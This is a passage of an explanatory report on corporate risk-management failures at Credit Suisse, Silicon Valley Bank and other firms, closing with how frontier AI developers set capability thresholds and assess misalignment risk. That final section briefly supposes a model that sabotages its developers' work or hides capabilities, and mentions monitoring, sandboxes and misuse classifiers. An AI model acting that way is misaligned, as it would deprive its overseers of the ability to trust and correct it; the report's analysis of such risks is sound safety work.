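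Staff also distrusted the potential exposure figures, because the bank had changed its method in January 2020 and found errors in the data. When a figure was high, they investigated or discounted it. In February 2021 specialists confirmed that the high figures were what the model should produce. Staff were right to doubt the model, but they had mostly suspected it of overstating the exposure, and on 5 March, three weeks before the default, it put the exposure at only about $220,000.

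The scenarios had a different weakness because they applied the same percentage fall to all shares in a market. Suppose a client has bet $100 on one company and $100 against the whole market. If everything falls by 30%, the client loses $30 on one bet and gains $30 on the other, so the measured loss is zero. If only that company's shares fall by 30%, the client loses $30. Credit Suisse encouraged Archegos to add bets against market indexes, which reduced the breaches but gave little protection against a fall in ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding.

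### Who saw the breaches

The business that served Archegos had its own risk unit, which belonged to the first line. After the unit's head died in February 2020, the bank gave the job to a sales executive who had covered Archegos as a client and had never worked in risk. A separate credit risk department formed the second line. In September 2020, its analyst for Archegos wrote to a supervisor that the people in the first-line unit who would have stood up to a client had left. The analyst had the competence for effective challenge but lacked the influence, and the unit's new head, who had more influence, also had a long relationship with the client.

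Credit Suisse had a similar, smaller failure in March 2020, when a hedge fund called Malachite defaulted and cost it $214 million. Malachite had brought in only $6.85 million over the whole relationship. Internal auditors found that the bank had given too little weight to limit breaches and had relied on static margin. The bank then set up a committee of senior managers to review risky clients, and Archegos was on the agenda of its first meeting, on 29 September 2020. The committee set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not discuss them again for more than five months.

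When the committee met on 8 March 2021, Archegos had about $21 billion of positions at Credit Suisse, roughly four times as much as the next-largest swap client. The committee wanted dynamic margin in place within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank was to ask Archegos for another $250 million.

In February, Credit Suisse's software engineers calculated that applying the margin rules for Archegos's other account to its swaps would require $3 billion more in margin. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the business's risk unit passed this figure to the credit risk department. The unit instead proposed terms that would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos did not agree to them and cancelled three calls at the last minute.

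Between 11 and 19 March Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion of gains on its swaps. The contract required these payments, but it also let the bank demand more initial margin at three days' notice, and the bank did not do so.

The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March, when it could not meet the next day's margin call. Archegos had appeared in the board's papers once, on page 47 of an appendix. The two co-heads of the business received weekly reports that covered Archegos, but each thought someone else was responsible for American swap clients. The investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired the committee and was also chief risk officer of the British subsidiaries, so one person approved exceptions that two might have checked separately.

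The investigation may not have covered everyone who should have known. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a Risk.net article, notes that American rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports on the subsidiaries that held the swaps. The law firm's report does not mention that duty.

### Why Credit Suisse did not raise the margin

The business was afraid of losing the client. When the credit risk department suggested asking the client for $1 billion, the head of the business's risk unit replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Colleagues had cited the right to demand more margin as a reason to feel safe, but they also called it a "nuclear" option.

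Credit Suisse earned about $16 million in revenue from Archegos in 2020 and was on course for $40 million in 2021. The committee's papers for March showed a possible loss of $1.46 billion in the worst standard scenario. Even ignoring all costs, $40 million a year would cover such a loss only if it happened less than once in about 36 years ($1.46 billion ÷ $40 million). That was a lot to assume about a fund that had lost 36% in 2018, so Archegos's departure would have been good for Credit Suisse.

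Archegos had always met its margin calls, including during the market turmoil of March 2020, and this reassured staff. In February 2021 Archegos told the bank that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin. The investigators thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about its positions elsewhere. But by then analysts in both risk teams had warned that other banks probably held the same shares for Archegos, and one had pointed out that they would all try to sell at once.

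Cost-cutting at Credit Suisse made it harder for risk managers to resist the business. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021. The business also failed to fund a $150,000 software change that would have helped keep margin in line with rising share prices, although Archegos would still have had to agree to the new terms.

Better margin terms might not have been enough on their own. Archegos told Credit Suisse that it was the only one of Archegos's banks not using dynamic margin on the swaps or setting margin on the two portfolios together. If that was true, Nomura had stricter terms and still lost about $2.9 billion. By contrast, Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. Still, the extra $3 billion in margin that the engineers calculated would have covered more than half of Credit Suisse's loss.

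Credit Suisse survived the default. UBS took it over in March 2023, after customers had withdrawn large amounts of money.

### How rising interest rates reduce the value of bonds

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the *Key Takeaways* chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The bank put much of the new deposit money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low.

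Consider a bond that pays $2 a year for ten years and then repays $100. If similar new bonds also pay 2%, it is worth $100. If new bonds pay 5%, nobody will give $100 for it. Its price falls to the amount that would produce the same payments at a 5% return:

price = 2/1.05 + 2/1.05² + … + 2/1.05¹⁰ + 100/1.05¹⁰ ≈ $77

The owner has lost 23%, even though the borrower will still pay in full. A similar bond with one year left would be worth $102 ÷ 1.05 ≈ $97, a loss of 3%.

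Suppose a bank funds $100 of assets with $92 of deposits and $8 of equity, and half of the assets are the ten-year bonds. The bonds lose about $11.60, which is more than the bank's equity. Accounting rules let a bank ignore this loss on bonds it intends to hold until they mature, and it will get its money back if it can wait. But if depositors want their money sooner, the bank has to sell the bonds and take the loss.

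### Changing an assumption to remove a breach

To measure this risk, a bank estimates how much the value of its assets and deposits would change if rates rose. It uses duration, a measure in years of how sensitive a value is to interest rates:

fall in value ≈ duration × rise in interest rates × starting value

Deposits, like bonds, have a duration. When market rates rise, a customer who leaves money in an account paying almost nothing becomes more valuable to the bank, so the bank's debt to that customer is in effect smaller. The longer the bank expects customers to stay, the more this offsets its losses on bonds.

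Suppose a bank has $100 of assets with a duration of four years, funded by $92 of deposits and $8 of equity, and interest rates rise by two percentage points.

| | Deposits have a duration of 2 years | Deposits have a duration of 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of assets | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Fall in the value of deposits | $3.68 | $7.36 |
| Loss of equity | $4.32 (54%) | $0.64 (8%) |

If the board's limit is a 30% loss, changing one assumption can move the bank from a serious breach to a comfortable margin, even though its bonds and customers stay the same.

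According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, Silicon Valley Bank's managers responded to a limit breach in April 2022 by making "counterintuitive modeling assumptions" about the duration of deposits. Over the same period, they removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising interest rates. The reviewers concluded that managers had acted to protect short-term profits.

A bank may have good reasons to revise such an assumption, because no contract fixes how long money stays in a current account. But higher rates normally give customers a reason to move their money. Silicon Valley Bank also had only a short record of how long its newer customers kept their deposits, because about two-thirds of its 2021 balance sheet had been added since 2019.

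Credit Suisse's milder stress scenario had a similar effect. In both cases people had arguments for the change, but the bank adopted it while over a limit, and it reduced the measured risk. Someone providing effective challenge could ask whether the bank would have accepted the same evidence if it had made the breach larger. A simple safeguard would be to keep reporting the old measure next to the new one for a year or so, which would show how much of any improvement came from the new assumption.

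Fortune (2023) reported that the chief risk officer also left in April 2022 and was not replaced until January 2023. The vacancy left the bank without its most senior risk manager for most of the period in which rates were rising fastest, but it can't explain the bank's interest-rate risk, since the breaches began five years earlier.

### The supervisors' findings and the run

Supervisors had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve review's table of open findings lists at least five on liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it), all dated 2 November 2021. Two required immediate attention, and another concerned the bank's plan for obtaining cash in an emergency. Internal reports described in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentioned a breach of the bank's interest-rate limits in late 2021. Internal reports from June 2022 listed the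 bank among those with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital.

The San Francisco Fed spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank failed before receiving it, according to passages from the Fed's review quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a plan to strengthen its finances. The next day customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, as Hewlett (2023) of California's banking regulator told the Senate. Managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the following day, which would have brought the two-day total to roughly 85% of deposits. California closed the bank on 10 March.

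Many deposits were above the insured limit, so customers risked losing money if they stayed and lost almost nothing by leaving early. Once they all understood this, it was too late to raise capital or correct a model. The bank and its supervisors needed to fix the problem in the preceding year, when they still had time but no emergency was forcing them to act.

### Management, supervisors or looser rules

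In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's management first, then its own supervisors (Federal Reserve, 2023). It also blamed weaker standards after a 2018 law relaxed the rules for banks of this size. Its staff acknowledged in the *Preface* (Federal Reserve, 2023) that they had less than seven weeks for the review and the benefit of hindsight.

Few people have defended the managers. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that they had emphasised growth without adequate controls and ignored early signs of trouble. Fortune (2023) noted that none of the executives' incentive pay depended on managing risk.

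The economist Paul Kupiec put more emphasis on the supervisors. He told the Senate that anyone could see from Silicon Valley Bank's ordinary regulatory reports, without a complicated stress test, that it was probably insolvent at market prices by early March (Kupiec, 2023). The inspector general found that the Federal Reserve's approach to supervising the bank had not kept pace with its growing risks.

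Commentators disagree most about the 2018 law. Alexa Philo, a former bank examiner quoted by Fortune, wanted the Federal Reserve to reverse the "dangerous deregulation". American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* instead blames inflation, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases, and the bank's managers and supervisors. The Virginia Bankers Association argues that the stress tests the law removed covered broad economic scenarios and might have missed Silicon Valley Bank's problems. It adds that the law still required the bank to have a chief risk officer.

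According to the review, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

Management seems most responsible, because it knew about the breach, changed the assumption and removed the hedges. Supervisors come next, since they had much of the same information for more than a year. Looser rules probably made the bank weaker, but a bank that responded to a breached limit by changing the calculation might have done the same with an additional limit.

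### The four questions applied to both banks

Both banks identified the risk that hurt them. This was an improvement on UBS in 2007, whose reports showed its most dangerous positions as having no risk.

The banks' risk frameworks did less well at estimating the size of the risk. Credit Suisse's largest scenario estimate, $1.46 billion, was little more than a quarter of its eventual loss, because the scenarios left out the risk of holding so many shares in a few companies. But the estimate was almost three times the limit, which was enough to justify action. When one of Silicon Valley Bank's measures showed too much risk, the bank replaced it with one that showed less.

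At Credit Suisse, the information reached a committee with the authority to act but went no higher until the day before the default. Silicon Valley Bank's board had set the limits, and the Federal Reserve knew by late 2021 that the bank had breached one.

The main failure at both banks was a failure to act. Credit Suisse had the contractual right to demand more margin and chose not to use it, while Silicon Valley Bank removed protection it already had. Neither bank had to settle a scientific dispute before acting, whereas TEPCO's managers believed they had to.

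Two failures can't show that the post-2008 reforms did not work, since banks that acted in time don't become case studies.

### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the American banking regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following SR 26-2, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

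The regulators said they drew on fifteen years of experience and industry comments, and wanted banks to match their effort to the risk of each model. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. This concern is reasonable, because a small bank that spends heavily on documenting harmless models has less to spend on its dangerous ones.

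The new text keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, independence, and enough standing to bring about change. The definition no longer includes incentives, though a later passage mentions them as a possible conflict of interest. The regulators also write that the quality of validation depends on its rigor "rather than on organizational structure". That is true in principle, but structure mattered a great deal at Credit Suisse, because the head of the first-line risk unit was also the main contact for the client.

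The definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic, such as a basic spreadsheet calculation. This will save work, but a simple calculation can still depend on a dangerous assumption, as the deposit example shows.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Regulators excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and expect banks to rely on their general risk management for now. The *American Banker* opinion column "Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered" (2026) agrees that SR 11-7 did not suit large language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. Under SR 11-7 each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible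 for the result.

The exclusion is understandable, since detailed rules for today's AI systems could soon be out of date. But regulators could still have asked for effective challenge, which does not depend on the technology, without prescribing any particular test. The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

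## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The six companies failed at different points in the four-question test, as the table shows. The last column counts from the earliest dated sign the company could have seen that it might be mishandling this particular risk.

| Company | Identified? | Sized correctly? | Escalated? | Acted on in time? | From first recorded warning to disaster |
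|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | In part | No, reported as zero | Wrong figures reached the top | Not tested | About 5 months (DRCM's losses, early 2007) |
| Boeing | In part, never as one scenario | No | No | Not tested before the first crash; no grounding until after the second | About 6 years (slow simulator response, 2012) |
| BP | By the Gulf unit, not on the well's register | No | No | No | 3 months (internal review, January 2010) |
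| TEPCO | Yes | Height yes, probability never settled | To the nuclear division's heads, not the board | No | Almost 9 years (government forecast, July 2002) |
| Credit Suisse | Yes | Too low, but far above the limit | To a committee, not to top management | No | 11 months (exposure ten times the limit, April 2020) |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes | Managers changed the measure | To managers and supervisors | No | More than 5 years (first limit breaches, 2017) |

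*Risk management the revealing hand* argues that biases lead organisations to overlook important risks, and to underestimate and undermanage those they identify. The second problem was the bigger one in these cases, since all six companies knew about at least part of the risk.

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. BP had about three years if we count from the Baker panel's 2007 report, and TEPCO had about three if we count from its own 2008 calculation. But with any reasonable starting date, Boeing, TEPCO and Silicon Valley Bank had years to act, and they did no better than BP did with months. Some of the missing measures needed little time. The UBS desk could have stopped buying in a day, and BP could have repeated the pressure test that evening.

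### Whether a large loss proves a failure

Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, argues that a large loss does not by itself show that risk management failed. The paper's example is based on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than 70% of its capital in 1998. Suppose its managers had faced a 99% chance of gaining 25% and a 1% chance of losing 70%:

0.99 × 25% − 0.01 × 70% = 24.05%

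That is an excellent expected return. If the managers knew the odds and took the bet, their risk measurement was perfect, even in the year they lost. If the true chance of the loss was 25%, the expected return was only 1.25% and the bet was a terrible mistake. Stulz concludes that we can't determine from the loss alone whether the bet was good or bad.

That goes a little too far, because the loss is 25 times as likely if its probability was 25% as it is if the managers' figure of 1% was right. Someone who was 90% confident in the 1% figure, and thought 25% the only alternative, should be about 26% confident in it after the loss, though the loss alone doesn't prove it wrong.

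Stulz lists six failures of risk management: mismeasuring a known risk, leaving a risk out, not communicating it to top management, not monitoring it, not managing it, and using the wrong measures. Stulz excludes knowingly taking a well-understood risk, because that choice belongs to the board and top management.

All six cases still count as failures by this standard, though some more clearly than others. UBS and Boeing mismeasured the risk, and BP's well team did not list a blowout among its risks. Credit Suisse's senior executives never chose to risk billions on Archegos, because nobody told them about the exposure in time. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse might count as a bad bet if its directors had openly raised their limit, but its managers instead changed how the risk was calculated.

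TEPCO is the hardest case to judge. Muto knew the calculated wave height and chose to wait, and the academics the company consulted agreed. The case still counts as a failure, mainly because the board never discussed the calculation and the company took no temporary precautions while it waited.

Stulz judges decisions by their value to shareholders, so this standard, like ERM's definitions of risk, can leave out harm to outsiders.

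### Seven recurring patterns

| Pattern | Clear in | Weaker in | Not evident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classification removes the hazard from view | UBS, Boeing, BP | TEPCO, Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
| A reassuring indicator measures something else | UBS, BP, Credit Suisse | Boeing | TEPCO, Silicon Valley Bank |
| Limits are absent, moved or not enforced | UBS, Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank | None | Boeing, BP, TEPCO |
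| The checker depends on the checked | Boeing, Credit Suisse | BP, TEPCO | UBS, Silicon Valley Bank |
| Action waits for more study | TEPCO | UBS | Boeing, BP, Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank |
| Risk is lost between organisations or reporting lines | UBS, Boeing, BP, Credit Suisse | TEPCO | Silicon Valley Bank |
| Safeguards fail together | UBS, Boeing, BP, TEPCO | Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank | None |

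**Classification.** In three of the cases, the way a risk was classified left people little reason to look at it again. UBS called its bonds fully hedged, Boeing classed an MCAS failure as major, and the Macondo team recorded loss of well control as a medium cost. Stulz adds that organisations tend to expand the risks they don't monitor. The UBS desk kept buying, and Boeing gave MCAS more power without changing its severity class. TEPCO and Silicon Valley Bank fit this pattern less well because the hazard stayed visible. TEPCO's standard method had no tsunami source off Fukushima, but its engineers added one, and Silicon Valley Bank's internal measure showed a danger that its accounts left out.

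UBS, BP, Credit Suisse and Boeing all had indicators that looked reassuring before the failure. UBS's backtesting record was clean until 2007, when it had 29 exceptions, according to Stulz, so the indicator had looked best just before the crisis. BP was reassured by its injury rate, and Credit Suisse by the fact that Archegos had always met its margin calls. Boeing's simulator tests did measure the right thing, pilots' responses, but under conditions that were too easy.

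**Limits.** Only the banks relaxed their limits, probably because a bank can compare its exposure with a number every day. Nobody relaxed Boeing's very strict limit for catastrophic failures, but the company wrongly applied a different limit.

Only two of the six cases clearly show checkers who depended on those they checked, but NASA provides another. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it checked. Vaughan's *System Effects* reports that investigators found this arrangement still in place after a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003. BP and TEPCO are weaker cases because the doubts concern their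 regulators. MMS collected revenue from drilling, and NISA gave way when TEPCO resisted the 2002 calculation. Independence is not enough, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were independent and still acted too late.

**Waiting for study.** The main evidence for this pattern is TEPCO. UBS's leaders also asked for more analysis in early 2007, but the delay lasted months rather than years. Stulz offers one reason delay is tempting. Once historical data run out, estimates become subjective, and executives may see no reason to trust a risk manager's view of house prices over a property expert's. BP, by contrast, repeatedly changed its plan for the well without a formal risk assessment.

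Information about risk was lost between reporting lines in all of these cases except Silicon Valley Bank, where managers and supervisors had much the same information. In the 1990s, Union Bank of Switzerland, which later merged with another bank to form UBS, was building a system to add up its trading risks, but a very profitable group of traders used different computers. The bank let them keep those computers, and Stulz writes that they lost a large amount of money soon afterwards.

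A single event can undermine several safeguards at once. At Fukushima the same flood reached generators and switchboards, and on the MAX the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the alerts that distracted the pilots. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe how backups can also encourage people to take risks. Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, at each joint. Confidence in the second seal made managers more willing to launch in the cold, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues rank backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard.

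### How much six failures can show

If each pattern existed in half of all large organisations and had nothing to do with disasters, the chance of finding a given pattern in at least four of six cases would be 22/64, or about 34%. If the seven patterns were also independent, the chance of finding at least one of them in four or more cases would be about 95%. The counts in the table are therefore weak evidence that any pattern causes disasters. Better evidence comes from tracing what a pattern did in each case and comparing these organisations with ones that avoided disaster.

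The Senior Supervisors Group's comparison of eleven firms supports the patterns about reporting lines, indicators and limits. The flood protection at Tokai No. 2 shows that a company could act while waiting for a study. This report has no similar comparison for misclassified hazards or dependent checkers. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, complains that accident investigators never make such comparisons.

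Hindsight also affects which warnings get into the record. The night before Challenger's launch, 15 working engineers joined a teleconference about the cold. The commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify, according to Vaughan (2004). Choosing witnesses this way will make the danger look more obvious than it was. The last column of the comparison table may have the same bias, because all six companies must have received many other warnings about failures that never happened.

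### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and published it in 1984. He argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent one. In a complex system, small failures can interact in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, there is too little slack to stop a failure from spreading. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them separately.

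In a true system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong. None of the six cases meets that condition, and Perrow has rejected the label for some of them. An accident can appear to meet the condition until evidence of earlier warnings emerges. In 2011, Perrow presented Fukushima as the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster that Perrow's theory describes. A year later, after TEPCO had admitted that it had been warned, *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow 2012) attributed both Fukushima and BP's spill to management failures, which complexity and coupling had aided but not caused.

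The financial crisis is more disputed. Perrow (2010) argues in *The meltdown was not an accident* that key people knew they were exposing their firms and society to great risks. Palmer and Maher (2010), by contrast, apply normal accident theory in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, and recommend making the financial system less complex and less tightly coupled. UBS fits neither account very well. Its regulator found no evidence that its controllers had recognised the danger, which counts against Perrow's view. But an ordinary sensitivity analysis would have revealed the hedge's weakness, so the danger could have been understood.

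The Boeing case comes closest to the theory. Leveson and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, the movement produced a brief false signal. As its engineers had been told it should, the software treated this signal as a landing, and it shut down the engines too early. MCAS also did what Boeing had specified for the reading it received, but in that case a sensor had failed, and Boeing employees had asked about that very failure.

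Tight coupling is most useful for explaining the final stage of these disasters. The Lion Air crew had about six minutes, the Macondo crew less than an hour after the first anomaly, and Silicon Valley Bank about two days. By then only a quick and correct response would have helped. The theory doesn't explain why the companies did so little in the preceding months or years.

Normal accident theory also does not reliably predict which industries are dangerous. Leveson and colleagues note that Perrow places aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, although airliners rarely crash, and places mining much lower, although it has historically been very dangerous. Perrow acknowledged that the ratings might partly reflect how often each system had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

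### Normalization of deviance

Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters, and NASA had come to accept this as normal. In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In her explanation, engineers gradually widened their definition of acceptable risk, cost and schedule pressure made it seem reasonable to keep flying, and the organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem from the people overseeing it.

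The warnings were hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because after a repair there were flights without damage. Some were weak, because the damage seemed to come from unusual circumstances. Others became routine through repetition. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 12% per flight, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

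Credit Suisse fits this description best, because its staff grew used to seeing Archegos over its limits. Silicon Valley Bank's breaches also recurred for years. BP partly fits, because the crew explained away an alarming reading in one evening, much as NASA and its contractor accepted the unprecedented cold the night before the launch. UBS had hardly any warning signs to get used to before 2007, and TEPCO had one alarming calculation rather than a series of near misses.

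Vaughan had gone looking for misconduct at NASA and was surprised to find that managers had mostly followed the rules. Auditors likewise concluded that Boeing had followed the established certification process. The two banks, by contrast, had exceeded their own written limits.

The third part of the explanation, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy, applies more widely. At NASA, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments among engineers were reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review. This is a clear example of uncertainty absorption. Doubts about MCAS were lost in a similar way before they reached Boeing's chief project engineer.

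### High-reliability organisations

Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that in the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers in this tradition attribute the low accident rates to habits such as constantly watching for possible failures, being reluctant to accept simple explanations, and letting experienced front-line staff make decisions.

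The six companies lacked some of these habits. The Macondo crew, for example, accepted a simple explanation for a strange pressure reading. But the researchers chose their organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether organisations that fail also have these habits. Leveson and colleagues add that the organisations studied had stable, well-understood technology and few conflicts between safety and other goals. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without giving up much. A company launching a new aircraft in competition with Airbus faces much more conflict between safety and its other goals.

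On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can abort a landing. This works because aborting is almost always safe and the sailor doesn't need to understand the whole operation to decide. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had a similar right, but they thought the well was sealed. At TEPCO, stopping would have been enormously expensive. A right to stop is most useful when stopping has few drawbacks and the danger is easy to see, and tail risks often meet neither condition.

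### Risk management of nothing, and black swans

In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) criticises ERM itself. Power argues that ERM reduces risk appetite to metrics, when risk appetite also depends on values and on how an organisation makes decisions. ERM also follows a "logic of the audit trail" and tends to keep risks within organisational boundaries instead of dealing with the connections between them. Power concludes that the security ERM provides is limited at best and illusory at worst.

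UBS is a good example of the illusory kind, because its board was cautious and its measured risk was low while it held a $50 billion position. Similarly, BP had a bridging document with Transocean, but it did not deal specifically with major accidents. The stronger version of the criticism does not fit the later banks, because the limits at Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank gave correct warnings. Those banks needed people to act on the warnings, and a better concept of risk appetite might not have made them do so.

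Power suggests that business continuity management, which plans how an organisation will keep working after a disruption, may offer a better model. It helps with tail risks because a company can prepare for a loss of electricity, for example, without first agreeing on what might cause it.

In all six disasters, the company had a recorded warning about the kind of event that struck it, although the exact form was sometimes a surprise, as with the size of the 2011 earthquake. The disasters therefore don't support the defence that nobody could have known, which executives sometimes suggest by calling an event a "black swan". Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) describes such events as lying outside normal expectations, having extreme effects, and seeming predictable only in retrospect.

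Taleb accepts that an event can surprise one person and not another. In that sense, the losses were a black swan for UBS's board but might not have been for someone who had read the terms of the hedge. Taleb advises limiting the damage from extreme events instead of trying to estimate their probability. A cap on the face value of the bonds UBS held would have limited its losses.

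## How frontier AI developers manage tail risks

Frontier AI developers now do something close to what Taleb advises, which is to limit the damage from extreme events without first estimating their probability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous model capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions about training or release. Under these policies, developers mostly assess what harm a model could cause rather than how likely that harm is.

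### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July sets thresholds for four threats. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, one covering known weapons and the other new ones. The third is misalignment, in which a model that people rely on heavily pursues goals its developers did not intend and sabotages their work. The fourth involves models that automate research, especially AI research.

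The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before releasing the model.

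Anthropic's thresholds used to be closer to hard limits. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

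Suppose four developers each create an independent 1% annual risk of catastrophe. The total annual risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If one developer stops, the total falls to about 3.0%, provided the other three don't then take more risk. But each developer can compare the total with and without its own contribution and argue that most of the risk would remain if it stopped. If all four reason this way, none of them stops. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring its board to explicitly approve a risk report when such a comparison plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

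The company still promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if the company has a clear lead or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. It may also pause in other cases.

### One model and the threat of a new biological weapon

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its strongest public model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's handling of the threat of new biological weapons shows how it got from a risk scenario to a release.

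In the scenario, a well-funded team wants to build a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, but it cannot recruit any of the few hundred specialists who could guide the work. A model crosses the threshold if it can take the place of one of these specialists.

Anthropic could not test this directly, so it gave people demanding scientific tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the safety document published with the model. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

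Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which test results would determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The result of 3 out of 10 is reassuring, but without a cutoff chosen beforehand, the people who want to release a model also decide how to interpret its results.

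Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes different safeguards for the two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser protections, and organisations have to apply for it. The protections include classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions. The officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on each risk report, a broader assessment that the company publishes every three to six months.

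Three weeks after the release, the company held back its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The delay was to last six weeks, or longer if Amodei was not satisfied by January. This is better evidence than any policy document that the company will make some sacrifice for safety, although six weeks is short and Amodei himself decides whether to extend the delay.

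### What the "low" rating rests on

Anthropic also rated the risk of dangerous misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, updating the argument in its August *Risk Report* (2026). That argument has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The safeguards include monitoring how its own staff use the models, reviewing code changes, and running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

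Anthropic judges unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely" by combining four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Each kind alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

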